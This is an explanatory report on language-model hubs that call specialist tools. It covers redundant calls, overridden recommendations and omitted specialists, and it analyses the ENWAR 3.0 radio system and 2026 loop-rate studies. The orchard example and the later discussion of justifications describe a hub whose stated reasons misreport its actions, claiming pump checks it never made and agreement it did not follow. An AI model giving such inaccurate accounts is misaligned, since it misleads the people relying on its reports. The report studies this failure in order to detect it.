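# When a language model directs specialist tools: repeated calls, ignored recommendations, unexplained omissions and the checks on them

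## How a central model calls specialists, and the ways it can go wrong

In many AI systems, one large language model directs a set of specialised programs. A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word from a lot of text, and in the process learns to follow instructions and answer questions. It only produces text, so it cannot read a thermometer or query a company's database by itself. Developers therefore surround it with software that reads its output and acts on it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call the model and this software together an LLM agent in their Gradient Institute report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*.

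### Tool calls and the loop around them

The model interacts with outside systems through tool calls. A developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* gives the example of a user who asks about the weather in Paris when the model has access to a tool named get_weather. The model outputs a structured request that names the tool and gives Paris as the location. The developer's application runs the tool's code and sends back the result, such as 25 degrees, along with the identifier of the request. The model then either replies to the user or calls another tool. A single response can contain zero, one or several tool calls.

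The model proposes a call, and ordinary software executes it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." A developer's code can therefore record every call and refuse any of them.

Developers call this exchange an agent loop when it repeats until the task is finished. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the field, divides each turn of the loop into five steps. The agent takes in an observation, retrieves relevant information from its memory, proposes an action, puts the proposal through a check, and executes it. Executing the action changes both the environment and the memory for the next turn. OpenAI's basic version has no separate check between proposal and execution.

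A trace records every call in such a loop in order, with each call's arguments and result. Xu recommends also logging the prompts and outcomes so that developers can search the record for failures. The person who asked the question normally sees only the final answer.

### The hub, its specialists and an adviser

A tool can be as simple as a calculator or as capable as a forecasting system, an image classifier or another language model. Here, the hub is the central model that decides which tools to call and combines what they return. A specialist is a program or model that does one narrow job when the hub calls it. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this centralised layout with others, such as a decentralised one in which agents negotiate plans and no single agent is in charge.

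Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, describe the arrangement mathematically. The hub starts with a context C₀ that contains only the user's request. At step k, it reads the context so far, Cₖ₋₁, and assigns each of its n specialists a probability of being the right one to call next. The probabilities add up to 1. The system uses them to choose a specialist, calls it, and appends its output to the context, which gives Cₖ. Nothing is removed from the context in this description, so a mistake that enters at step 2 is still in what the hub reads at step 9.

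Some hubs also receive advice from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents this training as a loop between an agent and its environment. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result and adjusts its decision rule, the policy, to earn the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones. The finished policy can be quick and well tuned, but it responds only to the inputs its designers chose. For example, the policy in the roadside radio system of *ENWAR 3.0* (Nazar, Celik and colleagues, 2026) takes in four yes-or-no flags, one for each sensor.

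That narrowness is the main reason to pass the recommendation to a language model instead of letting the policy act alone. The hub can consider facts outside the policy's inputs, such as a message from an operator or a record of what went wrong last week, and it can state its reason. But this discretion also means that the hub can reject good recommendations as well as bad ones.

### An orchard on a frosty night

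Suppose a fruit grower uses a hub to plan frost protection. Sprinklers can keep blossom alive through a freezing night if they start early enough. The hub has three specialists. A forecaster predicts hourly temperatures and updates its predictions on the hour. A bud classifier uses photographs to estimate how far the blossom has opened, and so how much cold it can bear. A pump monitor reports which of the orchard's two pumps are working. The hub also receives a proposed start time from an upstream policy, a separately trained decision rule that makes its recommendation before the hub decides. The policy bases this time on temperature, humidity and wind readings. The grower has instructed the hub to consult all three specialists before it issues a plan.

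Tonight the policy recommends starting the sprinklers at 1 a.m. The hub calls the forecaster at 9:05 p.m., and the forecaster predicts that the air will reach a dangerous temperature at about 2 a.m. The hub then calls the bud classifier. At 9:06 it calls the forecaster again with the same arguments and gets the same numbers. It then writes a plan to start the sprinklers at 3 a.m., which it describes as in line with the recommended schedule. The plan also states that both pumps are ready.

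It never called the pump monitor, which would have reported that one pump was out of service.

| Failure | What happened | What should have happened | What a reader of the final answer would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant call | The hub called the forecaster twice within a minute, with the same arguments | One call, and another only after the hourly update | Nothing, except perhaps a slower reply |
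| Ignored recommendation | The policy recommended 1 a.m. and the hub chose 3 a.m. without giving a reason | A start at 1 a.m., or a valid reason for the later time | Nothing, unless the reader had also seen the recommendation |
| Unjustified omission | The hub never called the pump monitor | A call to the monitor, and a warning that one pump was down | Nothing that evening; unprotected trees by morning |
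| Justification that does not match the decision | The plan claims agreement with the schedule and two working pumps | A statement that the start is later than recommended and that the pumps are unchecked | A reassuring sentence |

Each of these failures has a legitimate counterpart that its definition must exclude. A call is redundant if the information available to the hub at the time showed that the call would bring no new relevant information and no needed change. The 9:06 call was redundant because the forecaster had not updated. A call at 10:05 would not be, even if the new forecast turned out identical to the old one.

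An override is any hub decision that departs from the upstream policy's recommendation. It is a failure only when the hub has no valid reason for it. If the grower had written that nobody could open the valves before three, the later start would have been sensible, and the policy, which receives only weather readings, could not have accounted for that constraint.

An omission is likewise unjustified only if the task required the specialist, the specialist was available and the hub had no valid reason to leave it out. If the pump monitor had been offline, the hub could have reported that and prompted the grower to check the pumps.

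The justification is the reason the hub gives for calling a specialist, not calling one, or overriding its recommendation. It matters for all three failures because anyone trying to tell a fault from harmless behavior that resembles it will look there first. But the same model writes the justification, and nothing in the loop forces it to match the trace. In the orchard example, the two disagree twice. The justification can also be false when the decision is right. For example, a hub could correctly choose to start at 1 a.m. but credit a pump check it never made.

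Existing tests make some of these distinctions but not all. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) distinguishes a model that never calls a needed tool from one that calls it and disregards the result, since the two can look alike in the final answer. In 750 of its tasks, the tool returns a value that contradicts what a model would probably remember, so the answer shows which value the model used. Another 250 control tasks need no tool. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4-Mini both used the tool cleanly on about 79% of the tool-required tasks, but they failed in different ways. The Qwen model skipped the tool in 19.9% of these tasks and disregarded its result in 0.7%, while the GPT model skipped it in 14.2% and disregarded its result in 5.5%. Grok-4.3 had the highest rate of clean tool use among the 19 models, at 86.3%. Soni's labels cover skipped tools, disregarded results, invented output and unnecessary tool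 use, but not recommendations from a separate policy or stated reasons that fail to match the call.

### Correct specialists, wrong system

In the orchard, every specialist was right, but the plan was wrong. The grower could have tested the forecaster, the classifier and the monitor on a thousand past nights each without finding a fault, because testing the specialists separately does not test the whole system. Reid and colleagues make the general point about safety: "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

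It is harder to say how often the hub is to blame. Zhu and colleagues labelled failures by hand in four systems for research, coding, web browsing and document retrieval. On average, they attributed 67.7% of failures to the hub, for errors of planning and routing, and 32.3% to the specialists. The hub's share was highest in the retrieval system, at 79.0%, and was still a majority in the web-browsing system, where the specialists did worst. The hub in all four was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the exact split may not carry over to current models. Zhu and colleagues also point out a bias in the count. A hub often tries to work around a specialist's bad result, which puts more strain on the hub, so some failures that look like the hub's began with a specialist.

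A cleaner method is to make the specialist perfect and see which errors remain. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) did this on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems, by supplying faultless calculator results to two models with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters. Before that, failures to take in or report a tool's output correctly made up less than 3% of each model's errors. With the perfect calculator, they made up 65.6% for the smaller model and 73.9% for the larger. These are shares of the errors that remained, so the increase does not mean that such failures became more common.

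An agent can make mistakes even when the correct tool is suggested to it. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) sorts an agent's decisions into whether to call a tool, which one, when and with what arguments. It then examines the failures that remained in an "oracle" condition. In every failure of timing, and in most failures over whether to call a tool or what arguments to give it, the correct tool was suggested to the agent at that point.

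Something similar happens without a central model. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025), four leading models of the time worked towards a joint answer on graduate-level science questions. At least one model was right in 95.5% of cases, but the joint answer was right in only 87.4%. Some of the loss seems to come from combining answers, whether or not a central model does it.

### Why a fault at the hub spreads

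The bud classifier receives photographs and returns a stage of growth. It has no information about the pumps, so it cannot detect that nobody checked them. Reid and colleagues observe that delegates in a centralised system generally cannot see the full task, so if the hub divides the work badly or picks the wrong specialist, the error affects everything downstream. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems with several agents, identifies the hub as a potential single point of failure as the number of agents grows. According to the survey, designers accept this risk because a single decision-maker keeps planning consistent and routing simple.

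A hub can also catch specialists' errors. Reid and colleagues imagine a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". Each later agent relies on the one before it, so the purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. A hub that compared the forecast with last year's sales could have caught the error before any materials were ordered. Zhu and colleagues found hubs that detected odd results and changed course, but some then lost track of the task and either repeated themselves or stopped too early.

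Some of the central model's failures are obvious. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes a user of CrewAI, a framework for building such systems, who complained that the manager model "does not seem to delegate the query to other agents". Less obvious failures are worse. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *OrchestraBench* that a task sent to the wrong place still tends to produce a plausible answer.

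Their experiments suggest that faults do more damage when they are harder to notice. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 work through chains of arithmetic in which each stage depended on earlier ones, planted a fault at the first stage and counted how many later stages it corrupted. An outright tool failure corrupted no later stages at any chain length, because the model did the sum itself. Less visible faults, such as corrupted context or conflicting outputs, corrupted an average of 0.93 later stages in a three-stage chain and 4.67 in a seven-stage one. Retrying did not fix the corrupted context or the conflicting outputs, because it reproduced the same error. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that part of this growth comes from the design, since a wrong number in a chain of sums carries into later ones. The model did not always recover from visible faults either. When they recast the same sums as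 a loan approval, the success rate after a tool failure fell from 100% to 70%.

The failures in the orchard example are all easy to overlook, and a single test of the whole system may miss them too. Yan and colleagues point out that the same agent can succeed in one run and fail in the next on identical inputs, because a language model's output involves chance. The five developers they interviewed wanted to compare repeated runs stage by stage and trace any difference back to the raw log.

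## A roadside radio system whose central model is scored on its calls

In May 2026, Nazar and colleagues published the design of ENWAR 3.0, a research system for keeping a radio beam on a moving vehicle. Its hub is a roadside language model, usually LLaMa 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. The hub calls four specialist tools, receives a recommendation from an upstream policy and writes a report on its decisions. The designers want it to call each tool it needs exactly once, and to give reasons that fit both the condition of the sensors and the policy's recommendation. People score its answers against these aims before deployment.

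### Keeping a beam on a moving vehicle

Millimetre-wave radio can carry a lot of data, but it uses narrow beams that a passing truck can block. In ENWAR 3.0, the vehicle has 16 antennas that can form 64 beams, and two base stations are within range. The first station has a camera, a radar and a LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances). The vehicle supplies its GPS position.

The best beam is the one that delivers the most power. This is the beam i with the largest |fᵢᴴh|², where h describes what the radio channel does to a signal and fᵢ describes the i-th beam. Trying every beam would find it, but that takes too much computation when the scene changes quickly, so the system predicts the best beam from its sensors. It takes a reading every 300 milliseconds (ms) and bases each prediction on the last five, which span 1.5 seconds.

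The perception specialist turns the sensor data into phrases the hub can read, such as "object at 15 m with radial velocity 2 m/s". The beam predictor scores each of the 64 beams. The blockage predictor estimates the probability that something will block the link at each of the next five readings.

The handover specialist recommends switching the vehicle to the second base station when, for at least five readings in a row, either the second station's signal is stronger by a set margin, or the first link is blocked and the second station's signal is stronger by any amount. With this wait, 3.5% of the specialist's switches across 500 test sequences were premature, compared with 41.0% for a version that switched at once.

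### Fifteen sensor combinations and a policy to choose between them

The beam and blockage predictors each come in 15 versions, one for each combination of one or more of the four sensors. Using more sensors does not always help. The beam predictor that uses all four has the best beam among its top three 85.8% of the time, compared with 88.5% for the version without radar and 59.0% for the version that uses only GPS.

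For blockage, the designers report the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted blockages that were real with the share of real blockages that the model predicted. The camera alone scores 98.1%, and all four sensors together score 93.1%. Camera and radar together score highest, at 98.4%, but they are not the best combination for beams.

The right choice also depends on which sensors are working. A separate classifier made of 100 decision trees checks each sensor for signs of trouble, such as blurred images or sparse LiDAR returns. It flags a sensor as degraded if more than 30% of its signal is impaired over five readings. The original recordings contained little bad weather, so the designers blurred and darkened images, thinned out LiDAR points, and added noise to radar and GPS. On this altered data, the classifier's F1 scores ranged from 97.8% for LiDAR to 99.9% for GPS. The designers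 do not report a test on naturally degraded sensors.

The upstream policy takes the four flags and recommends one version of each predictor, so it chooses among 15 × 15 = 225 pairs. Nazar and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning with this reward:

R = 0.9 (A_beam + A_block) − 0.1 (T_beam − T_block)

A is a predictor's accuracy, adjusted for its reliance on degraded sensors, and T is its running time. The second minus sign inside the brackets is probably a misprint, because it would give a slower blockage predictor a higher reward, although the designers describe both running times as penalties.

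They tested the policy over 1,000 simulated episodes, half with all sensors working normally and half with some degraded, and compared it with a random choice and a fixed rule.

| Method | Average reward | Optimal choices | Use of degraded sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.69 | 13.2% | 61.5% |
| Fixed rule | 1.04 | 67.1% | 38.7% |
| Trained policy | 1.25 | 86.6% | 12.9% |

The policy did best on all three measures, but the exact meaning of two of them is unclear. The designers define an optimal choice as the best-performing pair for the episode. A random choice among 225 pairs would find a single best pair about 0.4% of the time, but the reported rate for random choice is 13.2%, so the scoring must have been more lenient than that definition. The last column cannot be a share of all episodes, because random choice scores 61.5% and half the episodes had no degraded sensor to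 use.

According to the main text, the fixed rule picks the most accurate version among those that use only healthy sensors. It should therefore almost never use a degraded sensor, but in the table it does so 38.7% of the time. An appendix describes a different rule, which works down a fixed list of priorities. The policy's lead over a well-made rule could therefore be much smaller than its lead in the table. Four yes-or-no flags allow only 16 inputs, so an engineer could write out the best pair for each by hand.

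The 86.6% probably also overstates how good the advice is when sensors fail. Every episode with healthy sensors gives the policy the same four flags. If the policy always responds to the same flags in the same way, it was right in all of those episodes, because being wrong in all of them would have kept its score from passing 50%. That leaves about 366 optimal choices in the 500 episodes with degraded sensors, or 73%, so a hub would sometimes be right to override the policy.

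It is less clear whether the hub can override the policy's recommendation. In one passage, the hub combines the policy's output with its memory and the sensor flags to select the specialists. In another, the hub only requests a type of task, and a program called the agent manager picks the version. If the manager makes the final choice, the hub's report could contradict the recommendation without changing which predictor runs.

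### Priming: scoring answers and revising the prompt

The designers prepare the hub with a procedure they call priming. It has four steps:

1. The hub receives a scene, with the objects nearby, the condition of each sensor, relevant entries from its memory and the policy's recommendation.
2. It calls specialists and writes an answer with its reasons.
3. People score the answer from 0 to 10.
4. If the score is not above 8.5, they revise the prompt, by adding feedback or examples, and the hub tries again.

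The scorers consider correctness, justification and clarity. Correctness is whether the beam, blockage and handover decisions are valid. Justification is how well the calls fit the policy's recommendation and the health of the sensors. Clarity includes being complete and free of repetition. Nazar and colleagues ran ten separate sessions of up to 20 rounds each, and the hub passed the threshold within four rounds on average.

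Repeated calls have no separate score. The scorers deduct points for them, but the designers do not publish how many, or how the three parts combine into one number. A hub could perhaps pass with a repeated call if the rest of its answer were good enough.

The scorers give corrective feedback when the hub overrides the policy, and the designers do not describe an exception for overrides with a good reason. Priming may therefore teach the hub to agree with the policy even when the policy is wrong. In the designers' one example of an omission, the policy excludes a degraded radar and the hub must explain why it left the radar out.

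Nazar and colleagues compare priming to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's ratings. That method changes the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, while priming changes only the prompt. They state that the weights stay the same, but they also write that the hub "internalizes" the reasoning patterns and no longer needs the explicit template once deployed. If the weights are unchanged, the lessons of priming must still reach the model through its prompt or its memory. An appendix makes it less clear whether any weights changed, because it lists LoRA, a way of fine-tuning a model with a small number of extra weights, among the system's efficiency measures and does not specify which model received it.

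The printed mathematics does not match this procedure. The update equation is:

θ ← θ + ∇θ E[Rθ(s, a)]

Here s is the scene, a is the hub's answer, R is the score and θ represents the settings of the scoring rubric. The equation adjusts θ to raise the expected score, so taken literally, it would make the scoring more generous and leave the hub unchanged. But the designers describe the rubric as fixed, and they revise the prompt instead.

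The printed stopping condition is also reversed. It ends the loop when the score is at or below the threshold and the number of rounds is within the limit, so a hub that scored 2.4 on its first try would be finished and one that scored 9.1 would have to continue. The text makes clear that the loop should stop when the score exceeds 8.5 or the rounds run out. Anyone reproducing priming would have to follow the text and ignore both formulas.

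### One scene, three scores

Nazar and colleagues publish one priming session in detail, set at a city intersection with three vehicles and a stop sign. The radar is 42.1% degraded, above the 30% limit, and the other sensors are usable. The policy recommends camera, GPS and LiDAR for the beam and the camera alone for blockage. Something has blocked the link for more than 1.5 seconds, and the second base station offers a stronger signal.

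The first prompt asks the hub to choose a beam, check for blockage and decide whether to hand over. It also warns that repeated calls will lose points. The hub still calls the blockage predictor and the handover specialist twice each, and the beam predictor and the perception specialist once each.

Its written answer, which scores 2.4, does not mention the repeats. It picks the camera-only blockage model, gives five reasons, and notes that this choice agrees with the policy. It leaves out the beam and the handover decision, although the prompt asked for both.

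According to the feedback, the answer should justify the handover and give more detail about nearby objects, and the hub should call each specialist at most once. The second answer adds the objects and recommends the handover because the second station's signal is stronger. This time the hub calls each specialist once, and the score rises to 7.3.

The next prompt lists eight headings for the answer, from the state of the environment to the properties of the chosen beam, and the hub fills in all of them. It recommends switching to the second station and using beam 38, which points within about two degrees of the vehicle's bearing. This answer scores 9.1 and passes.

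In this session, a warning in the prompt was not enough to prevent repeated calls, but they stopped after specific feedback. How much the repeats affected the score is unclear, because the hub also supplied a missing decision in the second answer, and the gain of 4.9 points reflects both changes. The later rise from 7.3 to 9.1 followed instructions about format. All three answers concern the same scene, so the session cannot show whether the hub would avoid repeats in a new one.

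The designers' instruction not to call any specialist more than once is simpler than this report's definition of a redundant call, but the two mostly agree in this setting. The sensor readings do not change within one 300 ms interval, so running the same version of a predictor again should give the same result. The instruction would also rule out a second call to a different version, which could be useful if, for example, the first relied on a sensor that turned out to be faulty.

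### What a second call costs in time

The system has 300 ms to act before the next reading arrives. In the worst case, the 3-billion-parameter hub needs 222.7 ms to issue its calls and update the network. The slowest beam predictor then takes 66.98 ms and the slowest blockage predictor 59.47 ms. These two run in parallel, so only the longer one counts:

222.7 + 66.98 ≈ 289.7 ms

That leaves about 10 ms to spare. The hub's written explanation takes another two seconds or more, but the system does not wait for it.

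Nazar and colleagues do not calculate how much time a repeated call would add, but we can estimate it from their figures. Suppose the hub requests blockage prediction twice in the same set of calls, and the second run starts when the first ends. Beam prediction still runs in parallel and finishes first. The total is then 222.7 + 2 × 59.47, or about 342 ms, which is 42 ms over the deadline.

The result depends heavily on these assumptions:

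| Situation | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One call to each predictor, slowest versions | 222.7 + 66.98 | 289.7 ms |
| Blockage prediction twice, slowest version | 222.7 + 2 × 59.47 | 341.6 ms |
| The same, but the hub issues the second call in a separate step | 2 × 222.7 + 2 × 59.47 | 564.3 ms |
| Blockage prediction twice, with the versions recommended in the published scene | 222.7 + 54.56 | 277.3 ms |

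In the last row, the repeat adds no time. The camera-only blockage predictor takes 22.32 ms, so two runs finish in under 45 ms, before the beam predictor does. The handover specialist takes 3 ms, so calling it twice would also meet the deadline. The repeats behind the hub's score of 2.4 may therefore not have harmed the radio link, provided the hub issued them together.

Even without a repeated call, the margin is small. The designers assume that the hub prepares its calls while the classifier, the policy and the perception programs are still running, although it is supposed to consider their output. If the hub had to wait for the LiDAR processing, which takes 14.7 ms, the worst-case time would rise to about 304 ms.

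Missing one deadline would probably do little harm. An earlier version of the system, described by Nazar, Celik and colleagues in *ENWAR 2.0*, took a reading every 100 ms but needed up to 220 ms to predict a beam, so it predicted the best beam three readings ahead. In ENWAR 3.0, predicting five readings ahead instead of one lowers the best beam accuracy only from 88.5% to 87.1%. Missing deadlines regularly would be worse. If every interval ran 42 ms over and the system skipped nothing, it would be a full reading behind after eight intervals.

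Priming seems to affect speed more than a single repeated call does. Without it, the same 3-billion-parameter model with a fixed prompt template takes 618.8 ms to issue its calls, more than two intervals. Priming might save time partly through fewer repeated calls and partly through a shorter prompt, but the designers do not separate the two effects.

### 750 questions about the answers

To test the whole system, Nazar and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each of the 15 sensor combinations, 750 in all. The questions cover beam prediction, blockage, handover and the choice of sensors, and people wrote a reference answer for each. The "reasoning correctness" measure compares the hub's answers with these references. Definite values, such as the beam number or whether to hand over, must match exactly, while explanations need only have a similar meaning.

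For the details of the scoring, they refer to the first version of the system. There, Nazar, Celik and colleagues (2024), in *ENWAR*, gave this formula:

Correctness = ω × similarity + (1 − ω) × F1

Similarity measures how close the two texts are in meaning. A program converts each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. F1 here measures how well the facts in the answer agree with those in the reference. The weight ω on similarity is 0.25 by default, so F1 counts for three quarters of the score. An answer with a similarity of 0.96 and an F1 of 0.80 would therefore score 0.25 × 0.96 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.84. The 2026 paper does not give the weight used for ENWAR 3.0.

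With all four sensors, the full system scored 87.3%, against 69.4% for the same language model with a plain prompt. The plain version lacked priming, but also the policy, the long-term memory, and prompting to reason step by step. The designers tested these parts separately and in combination.

| Version of the system | Reasoning correctness |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 69.4% |
| Policy only | 78.3% |
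| Memory only | 81.9% |
| Step-by-step prompting only | 82.2% |
| Priming only | 82.5% |
| Step-by-step prompting, memory and policy | 84.9% |
| Priming, memory and policy | 86.0% |
| Full system | 87.3% |

Priming alone beat ordinary step-by-step prompting by 0.3 percentage points. Each of the 50 questions is worth 2 points, so the two are practically tied. Adding memory and the policy to each widened the gap to 1.1 points. Asking the model to reason in steps, which requires no human scorers, seems to provide most of the benefit on this measure. A much larger hub, a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, did not help much either, reaching 89.3%.

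None of this shows whether priming reduces repeated calls, because the formula for reasoning correctness compares two texts and does not use the trace. The hub could run the blockage predictor five times, write the right answer and still get full marks.

The score reflects the other two failures only indirectly. Suppose the reference answer names the camera-only blockage model and the hub overrides the policy in favour of radar. The hub would lose credit for a wrong fact, just as it would for naming the wrong beam. If the hub guessed the beam without calling the beam predictor, it would lose credit only if the guess was wrong. Any lost credit is averaged with that from every other kind of mistake, so the score doesn't show which failure occurred.

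Nazar and colleagues say they judge the hub's coordination by how accurately it selects models and how consistent its justifications are. But the selection figures they publish, such as the 86.6%, are for the policy, not the hub. They count the justifications towards reasoning correctness and give no separate result for them. They also list 13 difficult scenarios, such as fog and GPS jamming, and report that the system's action matched its own judgement in every one, although two of the rows are inconsistent.

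Neither the main text nor the appendices report how often the hub repeated a call, overrode the policy or left out a specialist it needed. Appendix J breaks reasoning correctness down by sensor combination, component and language model. Appendix K covers running times, memory use and hardware.

The priming sessions could have provided a first count of repeated calls. Ten sessions of about four rounds each would give roughly 40 answers, and the scorers had to know which calls the hub made for each answer to penalise repeats. The designers published call counts only for the intersection scene, where the hub called two of its four specialists more than once on the first attempt and none more than once on the second.

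## Repeated and needless calls

Unlike ENWAR 3.0's designers, several groups published counts of wasted calls in 2026, mostly for systems where one language model uses simple tools such as web search. The share of runs with wasted calls ranged from a fifth to more than four fifths, partly because the groups defined a wasted call differently.

### Three definitions of a wasted call

The strictest definition covers only a call that the model has already made and that returns exactly the same result. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, published in October, call this a loop. Let aₜ be the tool call at step t and oₜ its result. κ(aₜ) is the same call with its spacing and the order of its arguments standardised, so that differences in formatting do not hide a repeat. Each step then has a signature:

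xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ)

sₜ = 1 if xₜ = xᵢ for some i < t, and 0 otherwise

A step with sₜ = 1 is a looping action, and the loop rate is the percentage of runs that contain at least one. In one example, a model has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searches for an unvisited server and gets the position (3, 0). It later repeats the search twice without marking that server as visited, so the search can only return (3, 0) again.

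*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (Shahnovsky and Dror, 2026) counts an action as repetitive if it is identical to the one just before it, whatever it returned. Scrolling down a long page twice therefore counts as a repetition, although the second scroll brings new text into view. Including the result in the signature would prevent this. The paper's measure also misses a call that recurs three steps later.

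*CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) uses a looser definition that includes near-duplicates. A call counts as a repeat if it uses the same tool as an earlier call, the words of its arguments overlap with that call's by at least 0.8, and its result overlaps with some earlier result by at least 0.9. Overlap is the number of distinct words the two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. For example, searches for "frost warning Kent tonight" and "frost warning Kent tonight forecast" have an overlap of 4/5, or 0.8, so the second counts as a repeat if its result also meets the 0.9 threshold.

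The broadest definition covers any removable call. Ye and colleagues count a call as removable if deleting it, or merging it with a neighbouring call, would not break the chain of evidence behind the answer. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, reads the run and labels each call, since there is no formula for this. It can catch waste that text matching cannot, such as three searches that one better query would have replaced.

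But a removable call is not always redundant in the sense used here, which depends on what was known when the hub made the call. In one round of labelling, the judge could see the correct answer and the whole run. A search that found nothing useful is removable in hindsight, even if it was sensible to try. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LAMB*, come closer to judging by what was known at the time. They count an action as redundant if, given past observations and the rules of the environment, it neither advances a remaining part of the task nor settles a question that the task depends on.

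### Where the definitions disagree

| Case | Exact loop? | Redundant, given what was known? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a sensor again after it has had time to change, and getting the same value | Yes | No |
| Reading a value again after changing it, and getting the new value | No | No |
| Looking up a fact that the prompt already states and that cannot change | No, if it is the first such call | Yes |
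| Retrying after a timeout, and getting another timeout | Yes | No, for the first retry |
| Retrying a call that the tool rejected as invalid | Yes, if the same error returns | Yes |

Suppose the hub in the orchard checks the pump monitor every ten minutes and both pumps are working each time. The formula labels every reading after the first as a loop, although the grower would want all of them. The detector can also miss real loops. It requires the two results to match byte for byte, so a monitor that adds the time to each reply would never trigger it. Neither problem matters much in CodeGym, the set of simulated coding problems that Chen, Singh and colleagues used for most of their tests, because little there should change unless the model changes it.

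A repeated call can be useful after a change of state. When Qwen3-8B worked from summaries of its history, 24.9% of its steps were loops and another 10.6% repeated an earlier call but returned something new, so about three in ten repeated calls brought new information. The formula compares each step with all earlier ones, so it can still count an informative call as a loop. If a pump works, fails and is then repaired, the third reading counts as a loop because it matches the first, even though it shows that the pump is working again.

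A deliberate second check is harder to classify. Yin (2026), in *Redundant Checks Before Action*, gave a model a list showing which key opens a door, and let it open the door or inspect a key first. Yin told the model in the prompt that an inspection would only repeat the list, so inspecting was redundant. The formula does not detect this redundancy because the information came from the prompt, not from an earlier call. Outside this task, a second check can be worthwhile if the first source may be wrong or out of date, or if a mistake would have serious consequences.

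Whether a retry is reasonable depends on the error. A timeout may be temporary, so one more attempt is reasonable even if it also fails. A call with an invalid argument will fail again if it is repeated unchanged. If the call sends a payment, even a reasonable retry could send it twice.

ENWAR's rule of exactly one call per specialist is too strict for general use. It would forbid retries after a timeout and the three in ten repeated calls that brought Qwen3-8B something new. The rule does less harm within one 300 ms interval, because the readings don't change. A better rule would allow one successful call per specialist for each set of arguments and readings, and a limited number of retries if a call fails.

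### How often models repeat calls

Chen, Singh and colleagues ran several models on 300 CodeGym tasks, once with the full history and once with summaries. In the runs with summaries, when the history passed a set length, the software kept the instructions and the six latest messages and had the model summarise everything in between. The limit was 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) for the Qwen and Llama models and 1,400 tokens for Gemini.

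| Model | Loop rate, full history | Loop rate, with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% |

Looping is common even with the full history, and summaries made it more common in six of the seven models. The Gemini rates include tasks too short to reach the limit that triggers a summary. In the 139 tasks where Gemini 3.1 Pro had to summarise, its loop rate was 61.9%, compared with 33.1% on the same tasks with the full history.

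Both limits are far below what current models can hold, and the researchers set Gemini's low to force summarising. The right-hand column is therefore a stress test. A hub that calls four specialists and then answers would probably never need a summary, but one that runs all day would.

Ye and colleagues looked at 221 runs by Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and code. They found at least one removable call in 82.8% of the runs, and 68.0% of all calls were removable. Model size made little difference, with removable calls in 85.7% of the smaller model's runs and 80.2% of the larger model's.

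The waste takes three forms. The most common is a call that adds nothing relevant, such as a search on a side topic, another confirmation of a settled fact, or one lookup split into several. Such calls appeared in 90.7% of the runs that had any waste, and 42.2% of the runs where they appeared ended in a wrong answer. Repeated calls appeared in 63.4% of the runs with waste, with an error rate of 68.1%. The third form is an unused clue, where the model finds a promising lead but ignores it and searches elsewhere. This appeared in 41.5%, with an error rate of 73.7%. A run can have all three forms, so these error rates do not isolate the effect of any one.

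In one run, the results of six different steps included a link to the World Bank table needed to answer the question. The model never opened the link, used all 20 of its allowed calls and gave no answer. Only five of those calls had moved the task forward. An unused clue is closer to an omission than to a redundant call, since the main problem is the call that the model did not make.

The share of calls counted as needless depends heavily on the definition. In a later set of GAIA runs, the judge marked 61.0% of the 9-billion-parameter model's calls as removable. The text-matching test for near-duplicates flagged only 16% of calls, but that figure also includes runs by versions of the model trained to make fewer calls. Under Ding and colleagues' definition, 35.6% of Qwen3-8B's actions were redundant in ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory.

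Another kind of needless call is using a tool for something the model could do itself. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, gave 16 models a Python tool for school-level mathematics problems. On problems that a model got right at least half the time without the tool, it still made about 0.9 calls on average. This varied widely between models, with GPT-5.2 averaging 0.10 calls and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaging 0.98.

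Accuracy on these easy problems was usually lower with the tool, by 6.8 percentage points on average for the leading commercial and open models. Part of that drop may arise because the researchers picked problems where each model had done well without the tool, and some of those good scores were luck that would not repeat. The finding also applies only to specialists whose work the hub could do itself. A hub may be able to add two numbers without a calculator, but it cannot work out alone whether a pump is running.

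### Why models repeat themselves

One reason a model repeats a call is that its history has no record of the earlier one. Chen, Singh and colleagues took 300 points from Qwen3-8B's runs, just before it chose its next action, and made two versions of each history, one with the latest call and its result and one without. They sampled the next action eight times from each version. The model repeated the call 3.3% of the time when the record was present and 48.8% of the time when it was removed.

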